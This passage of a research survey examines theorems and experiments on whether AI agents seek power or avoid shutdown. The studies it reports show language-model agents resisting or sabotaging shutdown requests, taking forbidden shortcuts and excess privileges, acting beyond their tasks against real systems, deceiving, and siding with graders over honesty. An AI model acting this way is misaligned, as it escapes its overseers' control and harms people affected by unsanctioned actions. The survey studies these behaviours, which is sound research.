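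Avoiding shutdown can also be desirable. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a map-making robot whose owners would want it to avoid being deactivated. The count includes such cases along with the dangerous ones.

Turner has since become much more critical of this line of work. In a May 2023 note at the top of *The More Power At Stake, The Stronger Instrumental Convergence Gets*, a post about the $n/(n+1)$ result, Turner calls the post "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment", mainly because trained agents are not optimal and don't necessarily have their reward functions as goals. Turner and Tadepalli had already extended the counting argument to some non-optimal agents, provided that changing the reward function can redirect their choices. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* examines how much these theorems imply about existential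 risk.

### Rewards that ignore the added variables

The count also assumes that every final state can have its own reward. With ten binary variables and shutdown, a reward function is then a list of 1,025 separate numbers. Real reward functions are much simpler, and most depend on a few features of the world.

Suppose the reward depends only on whether the machine is on and, if it is, on the first of the ten variables. Three outcomes then differ in reward: off, on with the first variable at 0, and on with the first variable at 1. When the rewards of these three outcomes are permuted, two-thirds of the permutations favour staying on. The share is the same for an agent that controls only one variable, so controlling the other nine does not change it. Permuting all 1,025 rewards would still give 1,024/1,025, but nearly all the resulting reward functions would also depend on the other nine variables,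 in ways that no designer of the machine had in mind.

If the reward can depend in any way on $j$ of the variables and ignores the rest, the share of reward functions that favour staying on is $2^j/(2^j+1)$. If the reward depends only on whether the machine is on, $j$ is zero and the share is one half. The advantage of staying on therefore grows with the number of controllable variables that affect the reward, not with the total number.

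Turner and Tadepalli found a similar drop in Montezuma's Revenge, a video game in which the player explores a temple and collects four kinds of item. The first room contains only a key. If each possible screen can have its own reward, the guaranteed odds in favour of leaving the room are roughly the number of screens outside it divided by the number inside, a very large ratio. If the reward is instead a weighted sum of the items the player holds, with positive weights, the guaranteed odds are 3 to 1.

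Added variables can still matter as a means to something else, as rain does for the sprinkler program. This doesn't happen in the shutdown example because the agent can already reach every final state with certainty. If the agent could set the first variable only by setting one of the others correctly, it would have a reason to control both, even though its reward would still depend only on the first.

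### What counts as a state

Counting final states requires first deciding which situations are different states. In *MDPs are not subjective* (an MDP is a Markov decision process), Turner quotes a critic who thinks this choice can decide the result. The critic imagines a student who describes every action in a blog that nobody reads. If the model includes the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The states then form a tree in which every branch splits into the same number of further branches. Each first action leads to equally many final states, so no action keeps more options open than another, and all states at the same depth have the same POWER.

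The shutdown example shows how much can depend on such a choice. Suppose an agent first decides whether to stay on or shut down. At each of the next nine steps, one of two buttons goes down, with no effect except to leave a record.

| What the state includes | Final states after shutdown | Final states after staying on | Share favouring staying on, if no two rewards are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the machine is on | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
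| Also the buttons the agent presses while on | 1 | 512 | 512/513 |
| Also the buttons it presses after shutdown | 512 | 512 | 1/2 |
| Whether it is on, with a million kinds of "off" | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1/1,000,001 |

Turner once agreed that the theorems depended on subjective choices of this kind, but later concluded that they did not. The engineers who build an agent decide what information it receives and what actions it can output. These decisions, together with the way the environment works, determine the states and the connections between them. The claim that being caught by a ghost in Pac-Man is really "5 googolplex" different states is a claim about how the program represents the game, and anyone who checked would find it false. Turner accepts that if it were true, most reward functions would favour dying.

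For an agent that someone has already built, this reply seems right, because the modeller can't freely choose the properties that the third and fourth rows of the table require. The third row requires an unusual machine that can press buttons while it is off, and the fourth requires an agent that receives a million different signals for being off.

The critic's tree is plausible, however. A chatbot's state may consist of the whole conversation so far, so that every sequence of replies leads to a different state. If the conversation also always lasts the same number of turns, the tree is the correct model. In that case, the theorem gives no reason to expect one reply over another. But if some replies make the user leave, and the record stops when they do, those branches end early and the asymmetry returns. The asymmetry therefore depends on whether the record continues to include the chatbot's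 messages after the user leaves, and engineers could reasonably set this up either way.

Turner's reply also doesn't explain why the count should change when the agent's behaviour wouldn't. If the reward is 1 whenever the machine is on and 0 whenever it is off, the optimal policy is to stay on in every row of the table. Adding a record of button presses to the state only adds other reward functions to the comparison, which reward particular sequences of presses. Engineers can tell from an agent's design which states it distinguishes, but the design alone doesn't show which of the possible rewards anyone would use.

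## Whether the theorems apply to trained agents

The theorems about keeping options open assume that an agent follows the best possible policy for its reward function, which a trained neural network seldom does. They also count every permutation of a reward function equally, whereas a trained network's goals, if it has any, come from its training. Researchers have since dropped the assumption of optimality, but they have found it much harder to replace the equal counting with a realistic account of which goals training produces.

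### Retargetable decisions

Turner and Tadepalli consider any decision procedure with adjustable parameters $\theta$, which may or may not be a reward function. Let $f(B \mid \theta)$ be the probability that the procedure picks an outcome from the set $B$. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if permuting the parameters can turn a preference for $A$ into a preference for $B$. It is retargetable in $n$ ways if there are $n$ permutations $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_n$ such that, whenever the parameters $\theta$ favour $A$,

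$$f(B \mid \phi_i\theta) > f(A \mid \phi_i\theta) \quad\text{for } i = 1, \dots, n.$$

The permuted parameters must be ones the procedure could have, and two different permutations must never lead to the same parameters, even from different starting points. By the same counting as before, every orbit then contains at least $n$ times as many settings that favour $B$ as favour $A$.

The theorem covers some odd agents. In the Pac-Man example with three endings, an agent that always picks the ending with the lowest reward survives in four of the six permutations, just as an optimal agent does. An agent that always chooses death is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it. An agent that picks an ending at random meets the definition because no setting makes it favour death, and it survives two-thirds of the time. Since that agent isn't pursuing anything, "seeking power" means only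 that most settings lead to the larger set of outcomes.

The prediction also depends on what the parameters describe. At the start of Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five actions. Suppose only climbing down the ladder keeps the player alive. If the agent has a separate reward for each immediate action and takes the highest, at least four times as many parameter settings favour some other action as favour climbing down, and under those settings the player dies. If the reward instead depends on the screen the player sees 1,000 steps later, most reward functions favour climbing down, because a living player can reach far more screens. Turner and Tadepalli find agents that reward immediate actions less worrying, but also less useful.

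An agent must also be skilled enough for a change of reward to redirect it. DQN, a 2015 learning algorithm, doesn't learn to leave the first room when its reward depends on the items the player holds, so rearranging the items' values can't send it elsewhere. A better algorithm might be able to explore three more rooms and find a sword. If it stays in the first room because the key is worth more than the sword, swapping the two values sends it out. Go-Explore, which solved the game in 2021, can probably be redirected even more widely. Turner and Tadepalli infer that better training methods will produce stronger tendencies to keep options open. By the same reasoning, giving an agent a bank account doesn't change the count until the agent can learn to use it.

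"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" describes the step from video games to real-world agents as speculation. The step assumes that advanced training gives an agent internal goals and that different rewards would give it different ones. Turner's May 2023 note, which dismissed the earlier $n/(n+1)$ result, reflects doubts about this step. Common training methods use reward to adjust the network, making the behaviour that earned the reward more likely. This doesn't guarantee that the network will represent reward as a goal, or pursue it in unfamiliar situations.

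This objection rules out reading the 2021 theorem as a forecast about trained networks. It is weaker against retargetability, which requires only that changing the reward redirects the agent's behaviour, whatever happens inside the network. But the reward must be able to redirect the specific behaviour in question, such as avoiding shutdown, and success in a video game doesn't show that it can.

### Goals that fit the training data

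In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) allow the agent's goal to differ from the training reward. They define the training-compatible goal set as the reward functions for which the agent's behaviour during training was optimal. In CoinRun, where the coin was at the end of every training level, the set includes rewards for reaching the coin and rewards for reaching the end of the level.

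Krakovna and Kramar consider a trained agent that enters a new state, where it can shut down or do something else. They argue that because none of the states it can reach from there occurred in training, permuting the rewards of those states turns one training-compatible goal into another.

Take a goal for which shutdown is best. Swap its reward for shutdown, $r_{\text{off}}$, with its reward $r_{\text{rec}}$ for a recurrent state, which is a state that the agent can keep returning to. In this model the agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can collect the other reward repeatedly. The discounted number of visits to the recurrent state is

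$$V = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbf{1}(s_t = s_{\text{rec}})\right],$$

where $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ is 1 when the agent is in that state and 0 otherwise. Suppose $V$ is greater than 1 and no reward is negative. If shutdown was best, then $r_{\text{off}} \ge V r_{\text{rec}}$, so, leaving ties aside, shutdown had the higher reward. After the swap, the agent can earn $V r_{\text{off}}$ from the recurrent state but only $r_{\text{rec}}$ from shutting down, so it no longer shuts down. With $n$ suitable recurrent states, the agent avoids shutdown for at least $n/(n+1)$ of the training-compatible goals.

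The agent doesn't have to be very far-sighted. If it can settle in a state two steps away, $V$ exceeds 1 whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.5. For a state ten steps away, the threshold is about 0.82. These thresholds are lower because shutdown is rewarded only once. If being off earned a reward at every later step, as in Turner and colleagues' model, the swap could fail for states that take time to reach.

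Controlling more variables strengthens the conclusion because it adds recurrent states, just as it added final states in the earlier shutdown example. Each combination of values that the agent can set and maintain counts as a recurrent state.

The argument also seems to require that the agent could not have reached the new states during training. Suppose a door led from the training rooms to the new ones, but the agent never used it. Using the door would have been optimal for a goal that gave the new rooms a very high reward, so the agent's failure to use it would rule that goal out. An agent that receives a new tool after training satisfies this condition much better, because it could not have used the tool before.

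Krakovna and Kramar also assume that the agent learns a goal and acts optimally for it, that every training-compatible goal is equally likely, that there are finitely many states and actions, and that the agent can't return to any familiar state. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that their result still relies on an idealisation, but one about training-compatible goals rather than optimal policies.

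### Does training pick at random?

The argument relies mainly on assuming that all goals compatible with training are equally likely. Thorstad (2026) objects to this assumption in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Someone who finds an unattended albino snake could walk away, steal it, kill it or use it to scare children. Most people would walk away even if they had never seen such a snake, and adding more bad options hardly changes that. Yet if every goal that fitted their past behaviour were equally likely, the chance of walking away would be at most one half and would fall with each new option. Thorstad argues that modern AI systems also learn general features, such as what counts as theft, so a system that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one.

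CoinRun partly supports this objection, because the agent that ignored the moved coin still ran purposefully to the end of the level. If its goal had been drawn at random from every reward function that fitted its training, its rewards in unfamiliar states would probably have been scattered and its route would have looked arbitrary. Instead, it acted on a simple goal, reaching the end of the level, although the intended goal was the equally simple one of reaching the coin. The experiment is therefore evidence against the random draw, but also against trusting training to select the intended goal.

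An agent may also learn one of a few simple rules about shutdown. It could learn to obey every shutdown request, or to obey only when ignoring the request would bring a penalty. If every disobedient act in training brought a penalty, both rules would fit the training data, and counting states can't determine which one the agent is more likely to learn. Thorstad accepts that training may contain too few shutdown requests, but notes that Krakovna and Kramar's theorem doesn't show this.

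The philosopher Elliott Thornley proved in 2024 that, under six assumptions about preferences and choice, an agent tries to prevent shutdown if it prefers what it expects to happen if it stays on to what it expects if it shuts down. Thorstad replies that a shutdown request also gives the agent information, which may change what it expects. Suppose an agent values staying on at 10 and shutting down at 0. After an urgent request, it thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that staying on will cause a disaster worth −1,000. The expected value of staying on is now about −40, so the agent shuts down.

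The reply depends on the agent counting the disaster as a loss. An agent whose learned goal omits the harm would not have that reason to stop, however well it understood the request. Thorstad thinks the assumption that an agent would be this indifferent needs its own defence, because an agent can fail to do everything people want without being indifferent to catastrophe.

### What varied training favours

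Researchers can study how training changes the frequency of different behaviours instead of assuming a random draw. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) does this with a framework called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same total computing power, favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking, which means working out what earns reward and doing that.

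A calculation shows why variety in the training environments could matter. Suppose there are 1,000 training updates. A habit that works in only one environment has its odds multiplied by 1.02 at each update there, while a general strategy that works in every environment has its odds multiplied by 1.01 at every update.

| Number of environments | Growth of each local habit | Growth of the general strategy |
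|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 400 million times | about 21,000 times |
| 10 | about 7 times | about 21,000 times |

With one environment, the local habit easily becomes dominant unless it starts out far rarer than the general strategy. With ten environments, each local habit gets only 100 updates, and the general strategy can overtake it even if the strategy starts out more than 2,000 times rarer.

*Physics of RL* similarly finds, in a different toy model, that reward-seeking can become dominant even when it starts out rarer, if training has enough extra diversity. Real networks may behave differently, because learning one skill can help with another. The evidence on reward-seeking is also mixed. Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an effect in OpenAI's models that vigji (2026) failed to reproduce in the open model Olmo 3 (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*).

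Reward-seeking and power-seeking are different traits, but the same reasoning may apply to both. If gaining access or resources helps in most training environments, varied training could make seeking them a general habit. The habit should not spread if such behaviour rarely helps or training penalises it, even if many reward functions would favour it. Giving an agent many variables to control during training therefore matters partly because it creates more chances to benefit from gaining control.

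### From useful power to catastrophe

Even if most agents benefit from power, they may not want enough of it to endanger anyone. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad separates three easily confused claims: that some things, such as power, would help with many goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue them, and that these agents would do so to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank, even with no risk of getting caught, because Thorstad also values fairness and other people's welfare.

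A utility function can already include such scruples, because in the formal models it represents everything the agent cares about, including any harm to others. But the count then treats a function that assigns a low value to robbery as no more likely than its permutations. Thorstad describes someone who values helping an old lady across the road at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the values produces a mathematically valid utility function, but that doesn't mean the person could easily have had it. Adding blackmail and murder to the list creates many more permutations that favour crime without making the person more dangerous.

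Thorstad also tries to show that the same counting can favour a harmless outcome. Suppose engineers replace the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 1,000 states in which the agent could settle, and the outside world has 10, then 1,000 out of every 1,010 permutations of unequal rewards favour Dreamland. Either most agents would go there, in which case the danger has an easy solution, or they would see Dreamland as much the same as being off, in which case counting states is a poor guide to behaviour.

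Turner's argument that states are not subjective doesn't help much here, because engineers could build Dreamland. It seems more plausible that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will seek. An agent that wants to finish a task outside would have no more use for a thousand harmless dream states than for one. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) also models shutdown as a set of states that the agent can't leave, but it studies the fragility of an agent's willingness to accept shutdown.

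Thorstad's evidence that real systems have scruples is less convincing. When Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave sensible reasons. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence of what a system would do if it had the means.

The philosopher Dmitri Gallow argued in 2024 that some goals are convergent but that power-seeking is not among them. As Thorstad describes the argument, a superintelligent agent might favour keeping its options open, but disempowering people could remove options by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with. The agent might also be content that an option remains possible, and not try to make that option as secure as it can. Gallow also warned that defining power as the ability to pursue one's ends without cost makes it trivially true that power is useful.

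### When one situation gives more power than another

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) tries to find what is true in the idea that agents seek power, under weaker assumptions than the earlier theorems. Tarsney models decisions as trees with choice points, chance events with fixed probabilities, and a finite number of final outcomes. The agent's utility depends only on the final outcome, so there is no reward at each step and no discounting.

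A strategy specifies what an agent does at every choice point, and each strategy produces a lottery, which assigns a probability to each outcome. The agent's options in a situation $t$ are the set $\mathcal{L}(t)$ of lotteries that its strategies can produce. An agent has more power when this set covers a wider range of lotteries.

Tarsney represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random from a probability distribution. The distribution must treat all outcomes alike, rule out no region of possible utilities, and give zero probability to an agent that values every outcome equally. The results below must hold for every such distribution, and they compare four ways one situation can offer more power than another.

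| The more powerful situation has lotteries that... | Probability that a random agent chooses it over the other |
|---|---|
| include all of the other's lotteries and more | Above one half |
| surround the other's lotteries in every direction | 1 |
| include a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries and more | At least one half |
| surround a relabelled copy of the other's lotteries | Above one half |

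The first row follows from the inclusion principle and the fact that some utility functions make an added lottery strictly better. If two situations tie, the agent picks at random.

In the second row, the agent can always improve on its best old lottery by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. For example, suppose an agent has an equal chance of each of three outcomes, with utilities 1, 0.5 and 0. If it becomes able to move 10 percentage points of probability between any two outcomes, it can raise its expected utility from 0.5 to 0.6. Because this ability is certain to raise its expected utility, the agent will accept a small enough risk to get it.

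Tarsney uses these results to support more specific claims. If an agent that stays alive could do nothing and get the same lottery it would get by being destroyed, survival never removes an option. Gaining information doesn't remove one either if the agent gives up nothing to get it, because the agent can ignore what it learns. These cases are idealised, since an agent usually has to give something up to survive or to gain information.

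Relabelling, in the last two rows, means exchanging outcomes throughout a set of lotteries, much as the 2021 theorem exchanges states. Tarsney shows that a larger relabelled set isn't always more attractive. Suppose going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while going down offers a choice between lotteries with probabilities (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Exchanging outcomes 1 and 2 turns the upper lottery into the first of the lower ones, so going down offers a relabelled copy of the upper lottery and one more. But the agent is no more likely to prefer going down, because it prefers going up whenever it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2, which is as likely as the reverse.

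### Why many options have no ranking

Each of these four comparisons leaves many pairs of situations unranked, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking could serve the same purpose. Suppose two situations each have $n$ possible outcomes. In one, the agent can rule out a single outcome, leaving the rest equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to $3/(n+2)$, leaving each of the others at $1/(n+2)$.

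An easy-to-please agent assigns a utility of 0 to one outcome and 1 to all the others, so it does best by ruling out the bad one. A hard-to-please agent assigns a utility of 1 to one outcome and 0 to all the others, so it does best by making the good one more likely. The table shows their expected utilities when there are ten possible outcomes. Its last row adds an agent that can bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability, with the remaining 1 per cent spread evenly over the others.

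| What the agent can do | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome | 1 | 0.11 |
| Favour one outcome | 0.92 | 0.25 |
| Bring about any outcome with 99 per cent probability | 0.999 | 0.99 |

If we don't know an agent's goals, we don't know whether it is easy or hard to please. Almost every random agent chooses the first situation under one permitted distribution of reward functions, and almost every one chooses the second under another. Any ranking of the two situations would therefore give the wrong prediction for some distribution. POWER avoids this problem only because someone has already chosen the distribution.

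Near-absolute power, the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty, by contrast gives both agents in the table almost everything they want. An agent with absolute power could produce any lottery, so no alternative could be better. Near-absolute power is almost as good because expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change. Tarsney concludes that it would tempt most agents unless they already had excellent prospects or would have to give up a lot to get it. The easy-to-please agent is such an exception, because it does slightly better by ruling out the one bad outcome.

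This kind of power doesn't always come at other people's expense. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that they would accept anyone else's suggestion, so each has absolute power over the toppings. When people want different things and won't give way, one person's power does limit another's. Tarsney leaves to later work the question of when an agent would try to disempower others. The model also leaves out agents that dislike seeking power for its own sake.

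Tarsney argues only that anyone ignorant of an agent's goals has some reason to expect it to favour power, and that even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power should be worrying. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of real AI agents are random, so Thorstad's objection to counting permutations still applies if someone uses these results as a forecast.

### Narrow and wide control

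These results predict little about agents with narrow control, because such agents usually face trade-offs. The program that runs the dam might have to choose between a second valve and a better weather forecast. Each would make possible some lotteries that the other would not, so the choice depends on the program's actual objective. If the program could gain the second valve without losing any options, the theorem about inclusion would apply, but a program whose objective did not depend on the valve would still have no reason to prefer it.

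If near-absolute power is within reach, agents with many different goals have a reason to seek it, but they differ in how much they would risk. Suppose the two agents in the table can each favour one of the ten outcomes and can gamble on gaining 99 per cent control, with a utility of 0 if they fail. The hard-to-please agent would accept up to about a 75 per cent chance of failure, while the easy-to-please agent would accept only up to about 8 per cent.

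How much power counts as near-absolute also depends on the agent's goal. A program whose only goal is to regulate the temperature of one greenhouse may already control it almost perfectly, so more tools would be of little use unless they protected that control. A program with the same tools but a goal involving the world's food supply controls very little of what affects its goal. The incentive to gain power therefore depends on how much of what affects the agent's goal is still outside its control. Competition also limits what an agent can expect to gain. Tarsney notes that in a world of many strong rivals, trying to gain power usually carries great risks and closes off other desirable options, so the general theorems again predict little.

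## What experiments with trained agents show

The theorems do not show which habits training produces. To study this, researchers have placed language model agents in situations where they could take resources, ignore a request to stop or go beyond their task, and counted how often the agents did so.

People who describe this work often confuse seeking reward, exceeding a task and seeking power. A programming agent told to make a failing test pass may be seeking reward from its grader if it rewrites the test instead of fixing the program. If it reorganises files that nobody mentioned, it is exceeding its task. If it gives itself a permanent administrator account that could be useful later, it is seeking power. One act can fit more than one description, but each needs its own evidence. An agent that exceeds its task may have misunderstood it, and an agent that seeks reward has no reason to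 create the account if it expects the grader to disapprove.

### Changing one condition at a time

To measure the effect of scope, an experiment has to change what the agent can do and hold everything else fixed. The traffic simulation and the grid experiments with assistants did this for small agents, but few studies have done it for language models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) comes close. It gave ten models seven workplace tasks on an isolated computer with command-line tools. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking credits from another team's budget without approval or tampering with the controls that were about to shut down a machine. The experiment then varied the circumstances, with 210 runs in each condition.

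| Condition | Runs in which the agent took the shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline: policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure works | 4 | 1.9% |
| Baseline, with monitoring | 6 | 2.9% |
| Baseline, with a vague policy | 14 | 6.7% |
| Baseline, with success described as critical | 4 | 1.9% |
| The same, with existential stakes as well | 3 | 1.4% |
| Policy permits the shortcut | 17 | 8.1% |
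| Policy permits the shortcut, but it doesn't help | 1 | 0.5% |
| Policy forbids the shortcut, official procedure doesn't work | 37 | 17.6% |

The agents misbehaved much more when the shortcut was more useful, but raising the stakes made no difference. This fits the idea that control over an action is worth most when the agent's other options achieve least. In the baseline, an agent could nearly always finish the task by the official procedure, so the shortcut added little. The agents misbehaved most when that procedure stopped working and the shortcut became the only way to succeed. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues caution that the size of this effect is specific to how they built the tasks.

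A follow-up tested the two Gemini models on three tasks with the official procedure blocked. The agents took the shortcut in 13 of 18 runs, but in only 4 of 18 when they also had an approved way to report that they were stuck. Giving the agents an additional option made them better behaved in this experiment, though the sample was small and a reminder of the policy worked equally well.

The agents probably took most of the shortcuts to complete their tasks. The researchers examined all 86 cases (5.1 per cent of the 1,680 runs) and found that in 83 the agent was using the shortcut to get its task done. In 74 of those, it had tried the official procedure first. Confusion about the rules is a less likely explanation for most of them, because in 69 the agent had opened a document that set out the relevant limits. Only 11 of the 1,680 transcripts clearly showed an agent suspecting a test. Gemini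 3 Flash took the shortcut in 17.3 per cent of runs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 16.7 per cent, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never did. When the budget task had no approved solution, GLM-5.1 took another team's credits, whereas GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished.

*When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) studies agents that can choose between tools with different levels of access, any of which is enough for the task. Many mainstream models picked a more powerful tool than they needed, or switched to one after the weaker tool failed temporarily. Further training that took privileges into account significantly reduced this behaviour. The simulations lasted at most five turns, and the models may have chosen more powerful tools because they were uncertain which tool would work. The results still suggest that agents use extra access when they have it, even if they don't seek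 it out.

### Agents with administrator access

*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) gave seven models much wider control. Each agent administered an isolated Linux computer, could run any command, and worked through ten tasks in a row, such as creating a user account or securing remote access. The researchers counted an action as power-seeking if it gained access, gathered resources, hid activity or resisted termination beyond what the task required.

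The experiment compared four versions of the instructions. One threatened to terminate the agent if it passed fewer than 70 per cent of the tests, another warned that reviewers would look for shortcuts, a third did both and the last did neither. An AI judge flagged power-seeking in 14 of 700 tasks with neither message, 7 with the threat alone, and 15 in each of the other two conditions. People confirmed 40 of these 51 cases, or 1.4 per cent of all 2,800 tasks. The threat of termination therefore didn't increase power-seeking, though the numbers are too small to show a reduction. The judge also flagged all 40 runs in which the instructions told a model to seek power, so it could recognise obvious cases.

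More than half of the confirmed cases came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had a rate of 5.6 per cent. Much of its behaviour looks like confusion. It had access to the names of later tasks in the queue and started on them, based on guesses about what they involved, before anyone assigned them. Azarm and colleagues think that a separate category for such hallucinations would have lowered its score. Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes went back to repair earlier failures when its pass rate was below 70 per cent, and its output openly stated the aim of getting above the threshold. The judge classified some of this as self-preservation, but an agent that is given a pass mark and tries to reach it is arguably doing what its instructions imply.

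Power-seeking was also more common in long tasks. The judge flagged 1.0 per cent of tasks that took five turns or fewer and 8.7 per cent of those that took 16 to 20. Longer tasks offer more chances to misbehave, which probably explains part of the increase. Since every agent had the same administrator access, the experiment didn't test whether less access would have lowered the rate.

### Requests to stop

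Azarm and colleagues also told the agents to abandon their work, in a security alert containing a code that the instructions had mentioned. GPT-5.2 refused in about 40 per cent of runs and Claude Opus 4.6 in 60 to 70 per cent. The researchers counted these refusals as resistance to a change of goal, separately from power-seeking, which was far less frequent. Both models said they doubted the alert was genuine. It arrived as an ordinary user message, and Claude argued that someone could have stolen the code.

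In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents at work and asked seven models to continue from there. A model could stop, ask for a delay, refuse, or request a check of the sender's digital signature. In 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8 per cent of cases on one set of programming tasks, 3.6 per cent on a set of command-line tasks, and 1.4 per cent on recordings of real developers' sessions.

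The researchers had earlier run a smaller version without signatures. On the two sets of tasks in both versions, the rate of non-compliance was 12.0 per cent without signatures and 2.2 per cent with them. The researchers also hid false requests in data that the models read during the command-line tasks. The right response to these requests was to carry on with the task. The table gives the results for the command-line tasks.

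| Model | Didn't stop, with signatures | Didn't stop, without signatures | Stopped for a false request, without signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

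Without signatures, a model that readily stopped for its operator also tended to stop for an impostor. Adding the option to check signatures appears to have made most models easier to shut down. But the version with signatures also named a trusted operator and added a reminder to each request, so the option to check may not explain the whole improvement.

On the developers' sessions, 61 per cent of the failures to comply came after a check had confirmed that the request was genuine, so doubt about the sender doesn't explain all of them. Some models prioritised the task over stopping. When Kimi K3 was asked to stop because it had nearly used up its budget, it wrote that it needed "to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Others seem to have confused the options. In 18.5 per cent of the failures on developers' sessions, the model agreed to stop but chose the action for requesting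 a delay. On the programming tasks, the models gave no reason in just over half of the failures.

In 2025 Schlatter and colleagues reported that several models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism so that they could finish some maths problems. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal paper, points out that most models resisted more often when the command to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, whose instructions take priority over the user's. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues cite a follow-up analysis that attributes much of the sabotage to ambiguous instructions. *The Law of Stop* concludes that the experiments show that such behaviour is possible, but not that it is common.

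### Siding with the grader

None of these experiments tests whether an agent is seeking reward. An agent that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to do what its developers intend behave the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI distinguished the two by changing what models believed about the grader. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training.

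The researchers made two copies of each version and trained each copy on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
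|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The actions open to the model were the same throughout, so the difference comes from its beliefs. On 14 coding tests in another part of the study, later versions sided more with the grader's preferences about programming style, but there was little or no such trend in conflicts between other parties, such as users and developers. This counts against the explanation that later versions simply learn more from any document. Training that rewards cheating had a similar effect on the open model gpt-oss-120b, raising its average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points.

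This is good evidence of reward-seeking in that training run, but not of power-seeking. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might want approval for its own sake or as a way to avoid modification and gain influence later. Only the second motive would be a form of power-seeking, and their measure doesn't distinguish between the two.

It is also unclear whether reinforcement learning makes models seek power more than training on human feedback, where people's judgements of the answers shape the model. In 2025, He and colleagues built a benchmark called InstrumentalEval to test whether models based on reinforcement learning are more likely to pursue instrumental goals. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues class the benchmark as narrow and only moderately realistic. Comparing finished models is also difficult because models with different training usually differ in size, data and age as well.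 Højmark and colleagues avoided this by following a single training run, but they had no matching run on human feedback.

### Going beyond the task

The evaluation group METR rates incidents for "overreach" separately from deceptiveness. Its *June 2026 progress report* (2026) defines overreach as how far an agent knowingly went beyond the scope and boundaries the user intended. Two sets of incidents in 2026 show why the word "knowingly" matters.

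In July, Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) gave agents a cybersecurity exercise on a simulated network, with internet access deliberately left on. It found that in 10 of 122 runs an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), nine of these were among the 43 runs with its model Claude Mythos 5, which was running without its usual cyber safeguards. That leaves one in the 79 runs with other models. The institute knew of no resulting harm. In its technical paper, as quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the institute says it is uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people.

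A mistaken belief is an even stronger explanation for the four incidents in Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during exercises in which they had been told everything was simulated. A configuration error had connected the models to the real internet, which greatly increased their influence, although their instructions still described a closed exercise. In both cases the agents had a challenge to solve, and overzealous task completion explains their behaviour at least as well as a desire for power.

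The same caution applies to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI decided in September 2026 not to release. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back for directions. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) also describes attempts to deceive researchers and actions outside the assigned task. OpenAI evidently took this seriously enough to cancel a planned release. But both articles are accounts of a company's decision, without a comparison condition, and an agent can deceive and exceed its task just to finish a job, without seeking power.

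### Low rates and limited abilities

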